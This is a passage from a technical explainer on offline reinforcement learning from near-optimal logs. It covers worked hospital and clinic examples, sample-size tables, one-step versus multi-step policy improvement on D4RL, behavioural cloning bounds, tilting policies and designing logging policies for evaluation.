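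Jelley and colleagues fit the Q-function to logged returns only as a starting point, then continue with ordinary offline learning. This more than halved the training time on standard benchmarks. They warn that the fitted function is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate the value of actions missing from the log.

### A rare action with a bad follow-up

Suppose a hospital can start patients on drug A or drug B. With A, 78% recover. With B, 80% recover if someone adjusts the dose a week later, and 30% recover otherwise. The staff start 98% of patients on A and adjust the dose for only one in five of those on B, so the recovery rate for B in the log is $0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.3=0.40$.

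The logging policy's value is $0.98\times0.78+0.02\times0.40=0.7724$. The best policy gives everyone B and adjusts the dose. Its value is 0.80, so the staff are within 0.028 of optimal. For A, the bound on the gap is $0.0276/0.98\approx0.028$, and the true gap is zero. For B, the bound is $0.0276/0.02=1.38$, which is too large to rule anything out, and the true gap is 0.40.

An analyst who compares average logged returns will prefer A and lose only 0.02, but will be wrong by 0.40 about the value of B with good follow-up. A near-optimal log can therefore lead to a nearly correct decision even when the value estimate is badly wrong.

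Weighting and backward regression each remove the bias because they use only B patients whose dose somebody adjusted. But a log of 1,000 patients contains about four such patients. Their average recovery rate has a standard error of 0.20, ten times B's advantage over A. A fitted model used for simulation would rely on the same four people unless its assumptions let it use data from other patients.

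Errors in the other direction do more harm. Suppose that only half of the B patients with an adjusted dose recover. The staff are then even closer to optimal, with $\varepsilon\approx0.009$. All four of the relevant patients would still recover in one log out of 16, and a program that relied on their average would switch everyone to B, losing 28 recoveries per hundred patients. When the logging policy is near-optimal, changing it can gain at most $\varepsilon$ but can lose far more.

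### How much data a small gain needs

Detecting a true difference $d$ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about $7.85\,v/d^2$ patients, where $v$ is the per-patient variance of the estimated difference. When the logging policy is near-optimal, $d$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The table gives the number of patients needed to show that the best policy beats the logging policy, assuming known logging probabilities and a self-normalised estimate. The last column is for a randomised trial that gives each policy its own group.

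| Log | Loss of the logging policy, $\varepsilon$ | Patients needed in the log | Patients per group in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.0244 | 700 | 4,700 |
| Clinic whose doctors choose the best action with probability 0.99 | 0.0024 | 6,600 | 470,000 |
| Drugs A and B | 0.0276 | 410,000 | 3,500 |

The clinic's log is more efficient than the trial because 81% of the patients already received what the best policy would have given them. Their outcomes are used to estimate the value of both policies, so most of the noise in those outcomes cancels in the difference. If the doctors were ten times closer to optimal, the required log would be about nine times as large, not a hundred, because more of the noise would cancel.

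The hospital staff who use drugs A and B are about as close to optimal as the clinic's doctors, but an analyst needs almost 600 times as many patients to show that their policy can be improved, because only 0.4% of the hospital's patients received the best treatment. A long horizon also increases the amount of data needed. In the earlier example with 50 decisions, 90% agreement and a loss of 0.025, weighting whole trajectories would require about 420,000 of them if returns are 0 or 1 with an average near 0.8. How well the data cover the better policy therefore matters much more than $\varepsilon$.

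Another advantage of the trial is that it doesn't depend on sequential ignorability. A hidden confounder that biased the offline estimate by two points would matter little if the policies differed by 20 points, but it could account for nearly all of a 2.4-point gain.

### One step of improvement

A program could avoid evaluating distant policies, which is unreliable, by estimating the logging policy's own Q-values and moving only once towards the actions with higher values, while staying close to the logged ones. In the clinic, this single step finds the best policy. In the hospital, it picks A, because B's logged Q-value is 0.40, and it learns to adjust the dose for anyone who does get B. A second round would use this new follow-up rule, estimate B's value at 0.80 and switch everyone to B. That would gain the last 0.02, but only by relying on the four patients.

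*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* compared these approaches on D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets from simulated robots. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert. The one-step, multi-step and gradual methods below all used the same penalty for moving away from the logging policy. The multi-step method finished each round of evaluation and improvement before starting the next, while the gradual method alternated tiny updates to each. Each score is an average over three robots.

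| Source of the data | Copying the log | One step | Multi-step | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1.8 | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| Half-trained policy | 54.0 | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 67.3 | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |

One step of policy improvement did better than repeated improvement on the better logs and worse on the random ones. Random data are poor examples, but they cover a wide range of actions, which gives later rounds of evaluation more actions to learn from. When the experimenters mixed random trajectories with trajectories from half-trained policies, one step did better even when surprisingly few came from the half-trained policies.

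They also checked how evaluation error depends on a policy's distance from the logging policy. They took 90 policies from different points in training on one robot, fitted new Q-functions for them on held-out data, and found that the squared error tended to rise with distance. When a strong penalty kept the learned policy close to the logging policy, all three methods performed about equally, because the logging policy's Q-values are then about as useful as freshly estimated ones.

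The experimenters chose the strength of the penalty by running policies in the simulator, which a hospital could not do. The one-step method was less sensitive to this choice than the other methods, so its advantage would probably be larger without a simulator.

*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (September 2026) revisits the question with a different kind of step. It uses one estimated Q-function throughout and improves the policy in stages, with a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's policy. The number of stages can then change while the total movement the penalty allows, $T$, stays the same.

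On nine D4RL datasets, chains tolerated large values of $T$ better than a single stage did. For $T$ up to 1.5, a single stage averaged 66.6 and four stages 69.1. For $T$ above 1.5 and up to 10, the single stage fell to 41.9, while four stages averaged 79.9. This may be partly because the first policy in a longer chain moves less, and the Q-function learns from that policy. A control that anchored every later policy to the first one averaged 0.73 points higher than the chain, though it did better on some robots and worse on others. Re-anchoring alone therefore may not explain the improvement.

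The expert datasets are the closest match to a near-optimal log, and some chains failed on them. With randomised policies and a Q-function trained only on logged actions, a single stage kept its high score on two of the expert datasets at $T=1.5$, while longer chains collapsed. Another policy extraction method failed on the same data even with one stage. An expert log contains few examples of what happens after a wrong move, so each additional stage can move the policy into situations the Q-function was not trained on.

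### Imitating the log instead

The simplest use of a near-optimal log is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a program to copy the logged actions and ignores the rewards. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare its guarantee with that of a pessimistic algorithm. Let $C^*$ be the coverage coefficient of the best policy, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states, $N$ the number of logged steps and $H$ the effective horizon. If no trajectory can earn more than 1, the losses are at most, up to constants and logarithms,

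$$\text{cloning: }\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|\mathcal S|H}{N},\qquad\text{pessimism: }\sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}}+\frac{C^*|\mathcal S|H}{N}.$$

If the best policy produced the log, $C^*=1$ and the first term in the bound for cloning is zero. Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can then improve on cloning in the worst case. With 100 states, a horizon of 50 and a million steps, the bounds are 0.005 for cloning and 0.076 for pessimism. If $C^*$ rises to 1.01, the bound for cloning increases to 0.255, while the bound for pessimism hardly changes.

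The jump overstates the danger when the analyst knows that the log is near-optimal. The term $(C^*-1)H/2$ is a worst-case bound on the logging policy's loss, $\varepsilon$. In the clinic, the bound is 0.15, but the actual loss is 0.0244. Cloning reproduces the logging policy, so it loses about $\varepsilon$, plus any loss in situations missing from the log. A longer log cannot bring the loss much below $\varepsilon$.

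Offline reinforcement learning can beat cloning in some environments, even on nearly expert data. This can happen when a task has few *critical states*, where only a few actions are acceptable. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways but must be careful when grasping it. The rewards show that most approaches are fine, while cloning is trained to copy each one. It can also happen when the starting states in deployment differ from those in the log.

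The experiments used simulated robot arms, and success rates are in per cent. The algorithm was conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, and its settings were tuned without running the policies. The *noisy expert* logs are the same size as the expert logs but include failed attempts by an imperfect version of the expert.

| Task | Cloning, expert log | Offline learning, expert log | Offline learning, noisy expert log |
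|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

On the expert logs, the untuned version was no better than cloning on two of the three tasks. Results for a simulated hand that learned from human demonstrations were mixed, with cloning ahead on opening a door (86.3% against 79.1%). Noise in the logs had a much larger effect. The noisy logs record worse behaviour but include what happens after a mistake, so the program can learn to recover. This agrees with the coverage argument, although a simulated robot arm can fail thousands of times without doing any harm.

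### Asking about smaller changes

One remedy is to choose candidates that the log can evaluate. Kallus and Uehara, in *Efficient Evaluation of Natural Stochastic Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define candidates as changes to whatever the logging policy does. A *tilting policy* multiplies the odds of one of two actions by a factor $\delta$ in every state:

$$\pi(1\mid s)=\frac{\delta\,\mu(1\mid s)}{1+(\delta-1)\,\mu(1\mid s)} .$$

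For the tilted policy, the ratio $\pi/\mu$ never exceeds the larger of $\delta$ and $1/\delta$. If the doctors always treat a certain kind of patient, the tilted policy does too, so positivity holds automatically.

Doubling the odds of treatment in the clinic raises the doctors' treatment probabilities from 0.9 to 0.947 and from 0.1 to 0.182. In a log of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 925, compared with 140 for "always treat". The estimated recovery rate also changes little, rising from 75.6% to 76.0%. Ill and new patients benefit, but doctors also treat more patients who are well.

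Small changes to the logging policy still add up over long horizons. At a logging probability of 0.9, doubling the odds multiplies the second moment of the whole-trajectory weight by 1.025 per decision, or 3.4 over 50 decisions. At 0.1, the factor over 50 decisions is 36. If the odds rise by only 10%, the 50-decision factor is about 1.04 at either probability. Kallus and Uehara avoid most of this growth by assuming a Markov state and using marginal ratios.

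A candidate policy defined in terms of the logging policy $\mu$ is itself unknown in observational data, because nobody knows $\mu$ exactly. This raises the lowest variance an estimator can achieve. The usual double robustness also holds only in part, because some of the fitted components must always be correct.

People can also follow such policies more easily. An older person who exercises for an hour a week may agree to another 20 minutes, while a rule that assigns everyone the same amount ignores what each person can manage.

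A related idea works even if the logging policy never randomises. Narita and colleagues studied Mercari, an online marketplace that offered coupons to customers according to a fixed rule. The log contains only the outcome of the rule's decision for each customer, but customers just on either side of the rule's boundary are nearly alike. Comparing them gives the effect of a coupon near the boundary, which is the right effect for evaluating a policy that moves the boundary slightly. To evaluate a policy that changes more, they assume that the effect is the same for everyone. They estimated that a policy with more coupons would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. The method covers single decisions, and the further the new policy moves the boundary, the more the result depends on that assumption.

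### Collecting a more useful log

An organisation that can influence future logs can make untried policies easier to evaluate by randomising some decisions. Jiang and Xie note that systems making one decision at a time, such as recommenders, often add a small amount of uniform randomisation for this purpose. In the hospital, showing that B with an adjusted dose beats A by 0.02 would take a log of about 790,000 patients under current practice. If the hospital gave a random 10% of patients B with the adjustment, 34,000 would be enough. An even split between the two drugs would need 13,000.

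If the adjusted dose gave a recovery rate of 0.5, the 10% experiment would lead to about three fewer recoveries per hundred patients while it lasted. The hospital could reduce this loss by stopping early, because ruling out a drug that is 28 points worse takes far fewer patients than measuring a two-point advantage.

Deploying a deterministic policy produces a log with no alternative actions in it, which makes the next improvement harder to evaluate. In *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions*, Zenati, Bietti and colleagues (2020) therefore learn policies that keep some randomness, in a setting with single decisions. They discard a new policy if its importance weights show that the log can't support a reliable estimate, and otherwise test whether its improvement over a reference policy is statistically significant. Applied to a near-optimal log, this procedure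 will often keep the existing policy, which is usually the right response to weak evidence.

We can also design the logging policy to evaluate a particular candidate, which can be more efficient than running the candidate and averaging its returns. Suppose the candidate chooses with equal probability between an action that always returns 9 and one that always returns 1. Its value is 5, and its individual returns have a standard deviation of 4. If the logging policy instead chooses the better action with probability 0.9, the weighted returns are $\frac{0.5}{0.9}\times9=5$ and $\frac{0.5}{0.1}\times1=5$, so every sample gives the exact value.

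For one decision without reward noise, the general rule is to log each action with probability proportional to $\pi(a)\,|q(a)|$, where $q(a)$ is its expected return. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) extend this to many decisions in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*. They learn the required quantities from an old log, without a model of the transitions, and then collect new data with the resulting policy. Weighting keeps the estimate unbiased as long as the new policy covers the candidate, so errors from the old log reduce precision but add no bias. If the learned quantities are exact, the variance is never higher than from running the candidate.

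The design doesn't help with a deterministic candidate, since the formula gives back the candidate itself. It also depends on how the analyst scores outcomes. If the clinic counted deaths instead of recoveries, the formula would favour treatments that kill over treatments that work. This would estimate the death rate efficiently, but no hospital should use such a design.
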